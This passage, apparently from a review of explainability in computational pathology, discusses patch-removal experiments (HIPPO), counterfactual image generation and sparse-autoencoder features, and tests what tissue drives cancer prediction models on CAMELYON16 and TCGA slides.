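Some newer models do use the positions of patches. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) describes one that links each patch to its nearest neighbours. Shuffling the positions without changing the patches lowered its AUROC on a set of breast cancer slides from 0.984 to 0.951. Removing a patch from such a model's input also changes the surroundings of the patches next to it, so the measured effect is no longer due to the removed tissue alone. HIPPO is meant for models that ignore position, including some transformers.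 Kaczmarzyk and colleagues successfully tried it on one such transformer.

### Choosing the tissue

With HIPPO-knowledge, the researcher picks the tissue in advance, using a pathologist's outlines or software that recognises cell types. This is useful for testing a specific hypothesis, such as that the model needs the tumour.

HIPPO-attention removes the patches with the highest attention weights, for example the top 1%, and measures how the prediction changes. The change shows whether those patches were raising or lowering the prediction, which the attention map alone does not show.

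HIPPO-search finds influential patches without outlines or attention. It removes one patch, records the model's output, puts the patch back and repeats this for every patch on the slide. It then permanently removes the patch with the largest effect in the chosen direction and repeats the process with the remaining patches.

The three-patch example from earlier shows why the search recalculates after each removal. With all three patches present, removing B lowers the output most, from 0.76 to −0.20, so the search for positive effects removes B first. Removing A at that point would have raised the output most. Once only A and C remain, A's nearly neutral evidence dilutes C's negative evidence, so A ranks second because removing it lowers the output from −0.20 to −2.

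The search takes a lot of computing time. The CAMELYON16 slides have about 10,250 patches on average, so finding the top 1% takes about a million runs of the aggregator, unless the software removes patches in batches. Like patch flipping, the search can miss redundant tissue, because neither of two interchangeable patches stands out in the first round.

### Slides without their tumour

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues first tested models that detect breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. The CAMELYON16 test set has 80 normal slides, 22 with a macrometastasis (larger than 2 millimetres) and 27 with only a micrometastasis (0.2 to 2 millimetres). For each of six encoders, they trained five attention models from different random starting points and kept the one with the highest balanced accuracy on the test slides. This choice slightly inflates the accuracies. With the UNI encoder, the chosen model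 had a balanced accuracy of 1.00, while the five models averaged 0.98.

They then removed every patch that touched a tumour outline. This avoids much of the redundancy problem, because no other outlined tumour remains that could keep the prediction positive. All 49 altered slides should now be negative.

| Encoder | Balanced accuracy, original slides | Specificity, normal slides | Specificity, tumour removed | Sensitivity, tumour only |
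|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Virchow2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Phikon | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| REMEDIS | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.77 (macrometastases) | 0.92 |
| CTransPath | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| RetCCL | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The UNI model made no errors on the original slides, but it classified 13 of the 49 slides as positive after the tumour was removed. Nine of those 13 had contained macrometastases, for which specificity was 0.59. The CTransPath model was less accurate overall, but its false positives were no more common on slides with the tumour removed than on normal slides, so its positive predictions seemed to depend on the tumour.

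The last column shows the reverse test, in which only the tumour patches remained. Tumour alone was enough for the UNI model to make a positive prediction on all but one slide. The model's two results are consistent if, on some slides, the non-tumour tissue could also produce a positive prediction.

To locate that other tissue, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed a growing margin around the tumour as well.

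| Margin removed (micrometres) | UNI specificity, all 49 slides | UNI specificity, macrometastases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 128 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 256 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement came within the first quarter of a millimetre. The margin made little difference to most of the other models. The researchers also cut out 1,024-micrometre rings of tissue around the tumours and added them to normal slides. Rings from 10 of the 49 slides made the UNI model's average prediction positive, and rings from five did the same for the Phikon model. When the rings started 256 micrometres from the tumour, the numbers were seven for UNI and five for Phikon.

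Some of these "false" positives may be correct, because the test assumes that the outlines contain all the tumour. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues warn that 15 slides in the collection may have unlabelled metastases (*1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, 2018). Where a slide held two consecutive sections of the same node, the annotators outlined the tumour in only one. Ling, Lei and colleagues later judged many of the outlines in the CAMELYON collections inaccurate (*Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer*, 2024).

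Tumour in a second section would usually be far from the outline, so it might explain the six slides that stayed positive even with the widest margin removed, but it would not explain why specificity rose steadily as the margin grew. Outlines drawn slightly too tightly could explain part of that rise, but less easily the effect of rings that start 256 micrometres away. The UNI model probably uses tissue around the tumour, though the figure of 0.73 depends on how good the outlines are.

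### Is the surrounding tissue a fair clue?

A metastasis can change the tissue around it, so a model that has learned to recognise those changes has learned a real sign of disease. Pathologists also look beyond the tumour cells. *Pixel-level annotations of context region for trustworthy diagnosis*, which adds outlines of other tissue to 73 CAMELYON16 slides, describes this context as critical for diagnosis. The position-aware model in *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* depended most on the border between tumour and normal tissue. Its AUROC on CAMELYON16 fell from 0.973 to 0.921 when the researchers scrambled the links between patches at the border, to 0.941 when they scrambled links inside the tumour, and to 0.950 when they scrambled links inside normal tissue.

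Relying on the surroundings is therefore not an error in itself. On real slides the tumour and its surroundings appear together, and the UNI model was right every time. The cut-out slides show what the model would do if one appeared without the other, which matters only to the extent that this happens in patients.

A lymph node in which chemotherapy has destroyed the cancer is perhaps the closest real equivalent of a slide with its tumour removed. Treatment can replace tumour with dead tissue or scar, and Ling and colleagues removed 26 slides that showed a response to treatment when they cleaned the two CAMELYON collections. A model that detects metastases partly from the surrounding tissue might classify such a node as positive, so a hospital that planned to use the model on treated patients would need to test it on slides from those patients.

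### Small tumours in normal slides

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also added tumour to normal slides. They combined all the tumour patches from each of the 49 positive slides with each of the 80 normal slides, making 3,920 combinations. The UNI model detected the tumour in 98% of these and RetCCL in 63%. Then they added one tumour patch, 128 micrometres wide, to each normal slide. UNI missed it in 33 of the 80 slides, CTransPath in 28 and Virchow2 in 24. The other three models detected it in every slide.

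All 80 slides received the same patch, taken from a single macrometastasis, so the test shows how the models respond to that piece of tissue in different surroundings. The result for the UNI model may therefore be less alarming than it looks. The RetCCL model found the patch in every slide but had missed 39% of the real metastases. When the researchers instead added increasing numbers of randomly chosen tumour patches, UNI was the most sensitive model and RetCCL the least. For most models, sensitivity levelled off at about 16 patches, or 0.26 square millimetres.

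A single patch is also smaller than anything the models were meant to find. Deposits up to 0.2 millimetres across count as isolated tumour cells, and according to Litjens and colleagues, CAMELYON16 deliberately left out slides that contained nothing larger, though Ling and colleagues later reclassified eight of its slides as isolated tumour cells. A pathologist would still want to know about such a deposit, but failing to detect it doesn't contradict the model's perfect result on the test set.

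The softmax makes small tumours hard to detect on large slides. If all the normal patches on a slide have the same attention score, one tumour patch needs a score higher by the natural logarithm of their number to receive half of the total weight. That difference is about 4.8 for 127 normal patches and 9.2 for 10,000. An example in *BagShift* (2026) shows that one tumour patch can be enough in a small set. The predicted probability of metastasis was 0.73 with all 1,026 patches of a slide, 12 of which touched a micrometastasis. It was the same with 128 patches that included one of the 12, and fell to 0.28 with 128 patches that included none.

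Finally, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues searched for the largest area of tumour that a model could miss. They started with a slide whose tumour they had removed, tried putting back each tumour patch in turn, and kept the one that gave the lowest probability of metastasis. They repeated this until the prediction became positive. In some cases, up to 1.5 square millimetres of tumour, or about 90 patches, went undetected. A single round deposit of that area would be 1.4 millimetres across, well within the range of a micrometastasis.

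The 1.5 square millimetres is a worst case, because the search assembles the least suspicious parts of a tumour, and a real metastasis of that size would normally also include more typical patches. It does not mean that the models often miss tumours of this size, and the UNI model detected all 27 real micrometastases in the test set. However, although some of the missed patches contained fat cells along with the cancer, most looked much like patches that did trigger a positive prediction. A pathologist could not have told from the tissue alone which patches the model would miss.

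### A metastasis missed because of fat

One experiment used attention and tissue removal together. The CTransPath model had classified a slide containing a metastasis as negative. Its attention was strongest over fat and fairly weak over the tumour, which suggested that the fat had caused the error, but the attention map alone could not confirm this.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues outlined the fat, had two pathologists check the outline, and removed the fat patches without touching the tumour. The prediction became positive, and the attention moved to the tumour. The fat had caused the model to miss the metastasis on this slide.

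They then added the same fat to the other 48 slides with metastases to see if the models would miss those too. CTransPath and Phikon each changed from a correct positive to a false negative on one slide, UNI and REMEDIS on two each, and RetCCL on five. Because the fat usually did not cause errors on these slides, the experiment is better evidence for the cause of one particular mistake than for a general weakness.

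Removing the fat also doesn't show *how* it affected the prediction. The model may have treated fat as evidence against cancer, or the fat may have been neutral tissue that took attention away from the tumour, like patch A in the three-patch example. Removing other normal patches with the same total attention weight would help to distinguish these explanations.

Either way, the model broke the original rule of multiple instance learning, under which one tumour patch makes a slide positive whatever else is on it. If the model had followed that rule, removing normal tissue could never have turned a negative slide positive. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) used artificial data to test whether learning methods respect such rules. Of the post-2016 deep-learning methods it tested, only one appeared to. Some of the others could learn to treat the absence of something as a sign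 that a case was positive. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues deliberately produced such a model by adding a blue square to every normal training slide.

### Attended and searched regions in prognosis

No one can outline the tissue that determines a patient's survival, so for prognosis the researchers compared attention with the search. They trained a model on 1,022 breast cancer slides from 956 TCGA patients, 130 of whom had died, and it reached a C-index of 0.667. They then removed 1% of the patches from each slide in the highest and lowest quarters of predicted risk, with 256 slides in each quarter.

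In 102 of the 256 high-risk slides (40%), removing the patches with the most attention raised the predicted risk, which means those patches had been lowering it. A doctor who took the bright areas of the attention maps for dangerous tissue in those slides would have had the direction wrong. Among the low-risk slides, the most attended patches raised the predicted risk in only 20 (8%).

The patches found by the search always had an effect in the expected direction, and on average that effect was significantly stronger. This part of the comparison is close to circular, because the researchers scored the patches by the same effect that the search uses to pick them. But the 40% figure does not depend on the comparison with the search, and it is more useful to anyone who has only an attention map.

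The same caution applies to a test on brain tumours, where models predicted mutations in the *IDH* genes. Among 38 slides with a mutation that the models had missed, removing the 20% of patches chosen by the search corrected 76% of the predictions, compared with 16% for the most attended patches. A search that can discard a fifth of a slide might also reverse many correct predictions. Still, the comparison shows that judging maps by eye can be misleading. On one slide the two selections overlapped by 89%, yet removing the patches chosen by the search raised the predicted probability of a mutation from 0.24 to 0.93, while removing the most attended patches raised it only to 0.30.

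### Adding and removing lymphocytes

Tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes are immune cells that have moved into a tumour, and are an established sign of a better prognosis. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested whether the breast cancer survival model had learned this. They used software that classifies cell nuclei to find patches with more than 20 cells, including more than 10 immune cells and more than 5 tumour cells.

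Adding lymphocyte patches from low-risk slides to 253 high-risk slides lowered the average predicted risk from 0.37 to 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing them from 254 low-risk slides raised it from 0.002 to 0.005. The paper reports the second change as a 179% increase, but the absolute change is tiny. The low-risk slides stayed low-risk without their lymphocytes, so the model must also have used other features, as the researchers acknowledge.

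It is less certain that the lymphocytes caused the drop from 0.37 to 0.20. The added patches also contained tumour cells, and came from patients the model already scored as low-risk. The model may have responded to the appearance of those tumour cells, or even to the staining of their slides. A suitable control would be to add lymphocyte-poor tumour patches from the same slides.

In a related experiment on melanoma, a skin cancer, researchers avoided mixing tissue from different patients by copying each high-risk slide's own lymphocyte patches. Doubling the patches lowered the predicted risk by 2%, and multiplying them by 100 lowered it by 21%. However, the model's C-index was only 0.557, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

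The melanoma experiment imitates a treatment in which doctors extract a patient's lymphocytes, multiply them in the laboratory and return them to the body. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues stress that they were not testing whether the treatment works. They describe some of their results as an "average treatment effect", a term that in medicine means the average benefit or harm to patients. Here the "treatment" is a change to a set of embeddings, and the effect is measured on the model's output. If a model has learned that lymphocytes accompany longer survival, adding them will lower its predicted risk whether they protect the patient or only reflect some other property of the tumour. HIPPO can therefore show what changes the model's output, but not what causes disease. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*, by Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues, applies HIPPO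 to recurrence risk and has the same limit.

### Changes within a patch

HIPPO can only remove or add whole patches, so, like a patch map, it can't separate the effects of different cells within a patch. It also can't test whether the prediction would change if tissue stayed in place but looked different, for example if the same nuclei were smaller.

*SCALE* addresses this by changing the tissue itself. It shifts a patch's embedding towards a chosen visual feature, uses an image generator to make a matching patch, and runs the model again on the edited slide. In breast slides, editing a quarter of the normal tissue patches raised the predicted probability of tumour to about 0.9. Six pathologists, who didn't know which method had produced each image, judged SCALE's images more realistic than those of other methods in 91.7% of comparisons.

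HIPPO and image generators each have a weakness that the other avoids. HIPPO uses only patches of real tissue, but combines them into a slide that doesn't exist. An image generator can change features it wasn't meant to, such as staining or background texture, and the model may respond to those instead. Even when the image looks realistic, a change too subtle for a pathologist to notice can alter the embedding.

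## From where to what: naming the tissue features behind a heatmap

A heatmap gives a whole patch one colour, but a patch that influenced a prediction may contain large nuclei, lymphocytes, an unusually pink stain and a slight blur from the scanner. Howard, Hieromnimon and colleagues (2024), in *Generative adversarial networks accurately reconstruct pan-cancer histology*, point out that a map may correctly identify tumour tissue as important without showing which of its features made the prediction positive or negative. Location can also be uninformative. *SCALE* gives the example of a colon slide that a model classifies as free of cancer, where a map of the tissue supporting that classification might highlight the entire slide.

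Researchers have three main ways to name the tissue features behind a heatmap. They measure the cells in the highlighted tissue, generate altered images that change the prediction, or split the embedding into separate features. All three produce names such as "lymphocytes" or "prominent nucleoli". A named feature may only accompany whatever the model responds to, though the name is easy to believe because pathologists already use it. To show that the feature drives the output, researchers have to change only that feature and run the same model again.

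### Measuring the cells in the highlighted tissue

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues measured which cell types were highlighted in the heatmaps of a transformer that predicts HPV infection in head and neck cancer with an AUROC of 0.90. One program divided each slide into tumour, border and non-tumour tissue. Another outlined every cell and classified it as cancerous, inflammatory, connective, epithelial or dead. They then took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores, which are the strongest evidence for infection, and calculated the share of cells in each cell type and tissue type.

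Across the HPV-positive slides, cancer cells inside the tumour made up 51% of the cells in these patches on average, and inflammatory cells inside the tumour 18%. Individual slides differed widely, so the researchers clustered slides with similar profiles. They found four groups and one outlier:

- **Inflamed tumours.** Inflammatory cells inside the tumour made up 44% of the cells. A pathologist confirmed dense lymphocytes there, a known sign of HPV infection.
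- **Tonsil slides.** Many of the cells were inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and every slide in the group came from the tonsil.
- **Mostly cancer cells.** Cancer cells made up 74% of the cells and inflammatory cells 11%. In five of these slides the pathologist found no typical sign of HPV infection, and instead saw signs of an HPV-negative tumour, such as keratin production.
- **No clear profile.** None of the main cell measurements stood out.

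The tonsil group is the most worrying. HPV-related tumours are common in the tonsil, so a model could predict infection by recognising the site and ignoring the tumour, a possibility Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues raise. But the tonsil is naturally full of lymphocytes, so a model that treated lymphocytes anywhere as evidence of HPV would produce the same profile without recognising the tonsil. Cell counts cannot distinguish these explanations. One could test this by adding tonsil tissue from uninfected patients to slides from other sites, then repeating the experiment with lymphocyte-rich tissue from elsewhere.

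The profiles also describe the highlighted patches without comparing them with the rest of the slide. If 74% of all the cells on a slide are cancer cells, about 74% of the cells in a random tenth of its patches will be too. The group dominated by cancer cells may therefore reflect what those slides contain more than what the model picked out.

LRP did well when the same researchers tested it by removing patches, which is good reason to think the highlighted patches mattered to the model. But no one changed the cells within those patches. The analysis does not test hypotheses, although it systematically finds them, including some that a pathologist looking at a few maps would miss.

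### Building the model from named features

In *Human-interpretable image features derived from densely mapped cancer pathology slides*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2021) had earlier reversed the order, measuring the tissue first and then predicting from the measurements. They used more than 1.6 million pathologist annotations to train networks that label cells and tissue regions. From these labels they computed 607 features for each slide, such as the density of lymphocytes in cancer tissue or the roughness of the tumour's edge. Linear models then used the features to predict molecular properties in five cancers, including breast cancer. The AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, which the researchers describe as comparable to models that predict directly from the image.

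The named features certainly drive the output of these linear models, because the models have no other input.

Readers can still misread such a model in several ways. Many of the 607 features overlap, and training can divide weight among overlapping features almost arbitrarily, so a small learned weight doesn't make a feature biologically unimportant. The names also depend on the networks that measure the features. Their cell counts correlated with the pathologists' consensus above 0.8 for cancer cells and lymphocytes, but only at about 0.4 to 0.7 for plasma cells, macrophages and fibroblasts. Pathologists agreed with one another about as well. The list also explains only the model built from it, and it can't include a feature that nobody thought to measure.

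*Pathologist-interpretable breast cancer subtyping and stratification from AI-inferred nuclear features* uses a much shorter list of 25 features for breast cancer, which follow the Nottingham grading criteria. Its comparison model uses 512 unnamed features from a neural network. A pathologist can check 25 familiar features more easily than 607, but a model restricted to grading criteria can hardly avoid using grade as a substitute for subtype.

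### Generating images that raise the prediction

A model that already exists needs a different approach. Howard and colleagues built HistoXGAN, which turns an embedding back into a picture of tissue. It is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator *G* draws images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. The generator also has to draw an image whose embedding matches that of the original patch *x*. With *E* as the encoder, its training loss is

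*L* = *L*(realism) + 100 · |*E*(*x*) − *E*(*G*(*E*(*x*)))|

To explain a model, the software starts with the embedding of a real patch, generates an image from it and runs the model on that image. It then calculates which small change to the embedding would raise the prediction, makes that change and generates a new image. Repeating this many times produces a series of images with rising predictions, and pathologists describe what changes from one image to the next.

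Howard and colleagues applied this to two breast cancer models, one for mutations in *PIK3CA*, a gene for which targeted drugs exist, and one for a high HRD score. Four breast pathologists reviewed 22 series.

| Prediction raised | Changes, with the share of series that showed them |
|---|---|
| *PIK3CA* mutation | Pinker cytoplasm (68%), more invasion into connective tissue (63%), more cytoplasm (45%), more tubules (36%) |
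| High HRD score | Prominent nucleoli (59%), more lymphocytes (54%), crowded nuclei (45%), larger nuclei (36%) |

These features are much more specific than "the tumour". Running the model on the generated images confirmed that the changes in each series together raised the prediction, but it didn't test each change separately. If crowded nuclei and lymphocytes usually occur in the same tumours, the generator may draw both even if the model responds to only one.

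Pinker cytoplasm, the most common change for *PIK3CA*, needs particular caution because it could be a property of the mutated cells or a difference in how hospitals stained their slides. In the same study, one component, a change in stain, made up 69% of the difference between the directions that raised and lowered the prediction of a model trained to recognise which hospital had supplied a breast slide. No component exceeded 20% for a model that predicted grade. Howard and colleagues warn that their images reproduce any such bias in the training data and could lead to false conclusions about the tissue.

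They also argue that the method speeds up discovery, because 22 image series revealed associations that would otherwise take 200 to 400 annotated slides to establish. The two aren't equivalent, because the series show what a model learned from about 900 slides, while annotated slides show whether a feature occurs with the mutation in patients. The *PIK3CA* model had an AUROC of only 0.61, so much of what it learned may have little to do with the mutation. Annotations of real slides from the same collection were generally consistent with the pathologists' descriptions, and they are better evidence for the biology than the image series.

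The generator can lose information. Howard and colleagues trained a separate model to tell lobular from ductal breast cancer, then compared its accuracy on real patches and on HistoXGAN's reconstructions. On the collection used to build HistoXGAN, the AUROC was 0.96 for both. On slides from the University of Chicago, it fell from 0.88 on real patches to 0.79 on reconstructions. On another outside collection, it fell from 0.69 to 0.39, although that collection had only about seven lobular cases. An explanation based on reconstructed tissue is unreliable if the reconstruction removes the difference the model uses.

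HistoXGAN can also alter an image to change a model's attention and its prediction separately. For models of grade and cancer subtype, lowering the attention turned the image into benign-looking fibrous tissue. An attention map alone can't show this, because it gives a patch's weight but not the appearance that led the model to assign it.

### Turning lobular cancer into ductal cancer

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, used a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. Their method, MoPaDi, first converts a patch into an embedding *z* of 512 numbers and a noise pattern that preserves the layout. A classifier trained on these embeddings gives a score *s*(*z*) for the target class, and the software moves the embedding in the direction that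 raises this score fastest:

*z*′ = *z* + *α* · 512 · ∇*s*(*z*)

The number *α* sets the size of the change. The diffusion model then generates the image from *z*′ and the original noise pattern, so most of the tissue stays in place, whereas structures can move in HistoXGAN's images. For slide-level labels, MoPaDi edits the five patches that contribute most to the prediction.

Žigutytė and colleagues trained a model to distinguish ductal from lobular breast cancer, the two main types. Ductal cancers often form glands or nests, while lobular cancer cells tend to spread singly or in lines. The model's AUROC was 0.86, but it was 0.70 on an outside collection of frozen tissue. Two raters reviewed eight examples in each direction.

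When MoPaDi edited images of ductal tissue to look more lobular, gland structure was absent in seven of the eight examples, and single cancer cells appeared in all eight. In the other direction, both raters saw darker nuclei in five examples and more abnormal-looking cells in four. Larger nests of cancer cells, which one would expect in ductal cancer, appeared in only two. About 97% of the edited images received the opposite label at the largest setting.

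The edits towards lobular cancer match the textbook description well. Some of the most influential lobular patches showed only muscle with a few scattered tumour cells. The edits towards ductal cancer are less convincing, because the edited images still had more connective tissue and fewer epithelial cells than real ductal cancer. The model can therefore label an image "ductal" even if it doesn't look like a typical ductal cancer, which suggests that the model needs only some of the features a pathologist would use.

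MoPaDi explains a classifier built on its own encoder, so a hospital could not simply apply it to a classifier that uses UNI2. Each dataset so far has also needed a newly trained image model.

### Separating stain from structure

Žigutytė and colleagues did go one step further towards isolating a cause. They studied a model that predicts microsatellite instability, a result of faulty DNA repair, in bowel cancer. For each original patch and its edited version, they made two hybrids, one with only the new stain and one with only the new structure. With *f* as the model's score, the stain's effect is the average of adding the new stain to the old structure and to the new one:

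*φ*(stain) = ½ · [*f*(new stain only) − *f*(original)] + ½ · [*f*(fully edited) − *f*(new structure only)]

The effect of structure has the same form. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original scores 0, the new stain alone scores 1, the new structure alone scores 6 and the full edit scores 9. The stain's effect is then ½ · 1 + ½ · 3 = 2 and the structure's is ½ · 6 + ½ · 8 = 7, which add up to the full change of 9.

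In the real data, edits towards instability raised the score by a median of 8.9. The median effect was 7.4 for structure and 1.1 for stain, and structure had the larger effect in every patient. This is direct evidence that stain was not the main cause of the change, although software can't separate the two perfectly. However, "structure" is a broad category that includes glands, mucus and immune cells. The researchers also did not report the same analysis for the breast model.

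They also checked whether the edits only exploited a quirk of one network. On the edited images, the predictions of three other classifiers, built on UNI2, Virchow2 and CONCH, shifted in the same direction. The edits are therefore probably not invisible changes that affect only MoPaDi's classifier. But all the classifiers were trained on the same slides, so they could rely on the same shortcut.

In a blinded test, four raters mistook generated patches for real ones 42% of the time. This shows that the images look like tissue, but not that the raters would name the right cause of a model's prediction. Identifying the cause requires changing one property at a time, for example enlarging the nuclei without adding lymphocytes. *CPathOGen* (2026) aims for this kind of control by generating H&E images with chosen changes in position and shape to probe pathology models.

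### Splitting an embedding into features

The remaining approach examines the embeddings that the encoder outputs. *Prognostic RNA-splicing archetypes in breast cancer identified by extended pre-training* analyses six encoders on breast cancer images and reports that it is still unclear which meaningful signals the embeddings contain. A single entry in an embedding rarely has a clear meaning, since many tissue properties can affect it at once.

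A sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding as a longer list in which most entries should be zero or nearly so. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, expanded embeddings of 768 numbers into 3,840 features. The autoencoder computes the features *h* from the embedding *z* and then rebuilds the embedding from them:

*h* = max(0, *W*ₑ(*z* − *b*) + *c*)

*z*′ = *W*ₔ*h* + *b*

Training minimises

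|*z*′ − *z*|² + *λ* Σⱼ *h*ⱼ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding. The second penalises active features, so that the autoencoder describes each patch with few of them. To name a feature, researchers look at the patches that activate it most and ask what they have in common.

This makes it possible to take a patch's evidence apart. In the earlier three-patch example, patch B contained well-formed tubules and had evidence of 3 for "ER-positive". Suppose that a "tubule" feature supplies 2.6 of this, a "pink stain" feature 0.3 and the part that the autoencoder can't rebuild 0.1. Switching off the tubule feature lowers B's evidence to 0.4. If B keeps its attention weight of 0.3, the slide's output falls by 0.78, from 0.76 to −0.02. (The numbers are invented, and in practice the attention weight could change too.)

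Such a test would show that the feature drives the output, but not that its name is right. The feature might respond to the open spaces inside the tubules, or to the even spacing of nuclei around them. A complete explanation therefore also requires checking the name, by altering the tubules in the image and seeing whether the feature changes.

### Have researchers tested the features by intervention?

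Witte and colleagues tested features by switching them off. They had two versions of 8,141 prostate cancer samples, from different scanners. The versions came from the same patients but differed in image quality. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the versions apart and used its weights to identify the features that carried scanner information. They then set those features to zero and trained a new classifier to predict relapse within five years. The table gives the new classifier's AUROC.

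| Input | The two known scanner versions | Four unfamiliar versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| Without 256 scanner features | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| Without 3,500 scanner features | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gains are small, and accuracy on unusually thin sections stayed below that of the original embedding. Random removal was the control for a different measure, which compares how strongly the embeddings group by scanner and by patient outcome. The scanner features did carry scanner information, since removing them steadily improved this measure, while removing the same number of random features made little difference until about 1,000 were removed.

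It is less clear what the relapse predictions depended on. The classifier did about as well with 340 features as with 3,840, so the useful information must be highly redundant. Because the researchers trained a new classifier after each removal, the experiment shows what the remaining features can predict, not which features an existing model uses. Witte and colleagues displayed the patches that most strongly activated the relapse features, but left a rigorous evaluation by pathologists to future work. They also cite ProtoMIL, in which experts find and switch off features that respond to ink or staining artefacts.

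*SCALE* comes closer to testing both links, because it redraws the tissue before running the model again. Its autoencoder learned 12,288 features from 141 million patches of 32 cancer types. For each target class, the software selects a feature that is especially active in high-attention patches. In one example region, strengthening that feature to 40% of the maximum raised the target probability from 0.02 to more than 0.99.

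*SCALE* also examined HPV in head and neck tumours, using a different model from the one in the HPV analysis above. It associated HPV-positive tumours with a basaloid pattern, meaning dense groups of small dark cells, and HPV-negative ones with keratin. Editing half of the tissue patches towards the negative pattern changed the prediction almost completely. Editing towards the positive pattern raised the predicted probability of HPV above 0.5 only after half the patches had changed, and to only about 0.7 when all had. A prediction of infection may also depend on evidence that the basaloid feature does not provide, perhaps lymphocytes.

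*SCALE* compares edits in high-attention patches with edits in random patches. The high-attention edits had at least as large an effect in all nine tasks. This comparison tests the choice of patches. Testing whether the *named* feature caused the effect would require strengthening an unrelated feature by the same amount and measuring which other features changed when the generator redrew the tissue.

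The list of features may be unstable or incomplete. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, a result cited in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to prostate cancer. A feature that appears in only one of several autoencoders is a weak basis for a biological claim. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 87.8% of the original performance on medical image tasks with 10 features, few enough for a doctor to read. But a model may use a rare shortcut that such a short list misses, and a list of sensible features would then make the model look safer than it is.

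## Molecular heatmaps from bulk measurements: the 2021 breast cancer study

Some researchers have used heatmaps to estimate where in a tumour a gene or protein is active, which is more ambitious than explaining a prediction. Binder, Bockmayr and colleagues proposed this for breast cancer in a 2018 preprint, *Towards computational fluorescence microscopy*, which was published in 2021 as *Morphological and molecular breast cancer profiling through explainable machine learning*. Several members of the team had introduced LRP in 2015. Their models learned from bulk measurements, which give one value for a whole piece of tumour, but their maps have a score for every pixel.

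Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below come from the preprint and its supplement, which contain the detailed results. The published abstract reports a best balanced accuracy of 78% and accuracies of over 95% for subgroups of patients. Both figures match the preprint, but other numbers may have changed before publication.

### From one value per tumour to a map

Current models learn their image features from data, but Binder and colleagues used hand-designed ones because they had only a few hundred patients. With so few, a deep network might have memorised the training cases instead of learning general patterns.

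The study's software examined small circles of tissue, spaced three pixels apart and each slightly larger than the nucleus of a cancer cell. It described each circle with 256 numbers that record the direction and strength of edges in the red and blue colour channels. The team left out measures of colour intensity to make the models less sensitive to staining. A clustering program then grouped the descriptions into 510 typical patterns, known as visual words. The software matched each circle to the four words it most resembled and calculated how common each word was in the whole image. The classifier received only these 510 frequencies, so it had no information about where in the image a pattern occurred.

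The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which compares a new tumour with the training tumours. Its output is

*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σᵢ *c*ᵢ Σₖ min(*t*ᵢₖ, *x*ₖ)

Here *x*ₖ is the frequency of word *k* in the new tumour, and *t*ᵢₖ is its frequency in training tumour *i*. Training determines the constant *b* and the weights *c*ᵢ. The weight is positive or zero for training tumours with a high value of the molecule, and negative or zero for those with a low value. A positive output means the predicted class is "high".

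Because the output is a sum over words, LRP can divide it exactly. Word *k* gets the relevance

*r*ₖ = *b*/510 + Σᵢ *c*ᵢ min(*t*ᵢₖ, *x*ₖ)

An invented example has three words, *b* = 0 and two training tumours, a high one weighted 1 and a low one weighted −1.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High training tumour | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Low training tumour | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
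| New tumour | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Overlap with high tumour | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Overlap with low tumour | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Relevance | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The new tumour overlaps slightly more with the high one, so the output is 0.1. LRP then divides each word's relevance among the circles that matched it, and each pixel's score is the sum of the scores of the circles covering it. Red marks evidence for a high value, blue marks evidence for a low one, and green is neutral.

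The classifier thus learns which textures are more common in tumours with a high value, and the map shows where those textures occur in a new tumour. The training data do not indicate where in a tumour the molecule was. If two spots have the same texture but only one contains the protein, the classifier cannot distinguish them.

The colours also depend on rescaling. The software splits the image into overlapping tiles (102 pixels wide according to the main text, 201 according to the supplement). The preprint's formulas divide the scores in each tile by that tile's largest score before averaging the tiles. Weak evidence in one tile may therefore look as vivid as strong evidence in another. Binder and colleagues cite earlier tests of LRP on this kind of classifier, but they did not test the molecular maps by removing tissue.

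### What the models could predict

TCGA supplied images and molecular data for up to 565 patients. Binder and colleagues trained separate classifiers for more than 60,000 molecular features. They tested the classifiers by cross-validation, predicting each patient's features with models trained on other patients from the same collection.

| Measurement | Patients | Features tested | Predictable | Best balanced accuracy | Upper limit on false discoveries |
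|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 563 | 20,530 | 7,076 | 0.76 | 4.6% |
| DNA methylation | 400 | 19,953 | 5,946 | 0.78 | 15.5% |
| Gene copy number | 555 | 24,775 | 5,274 | 0.70 | 11.7% |
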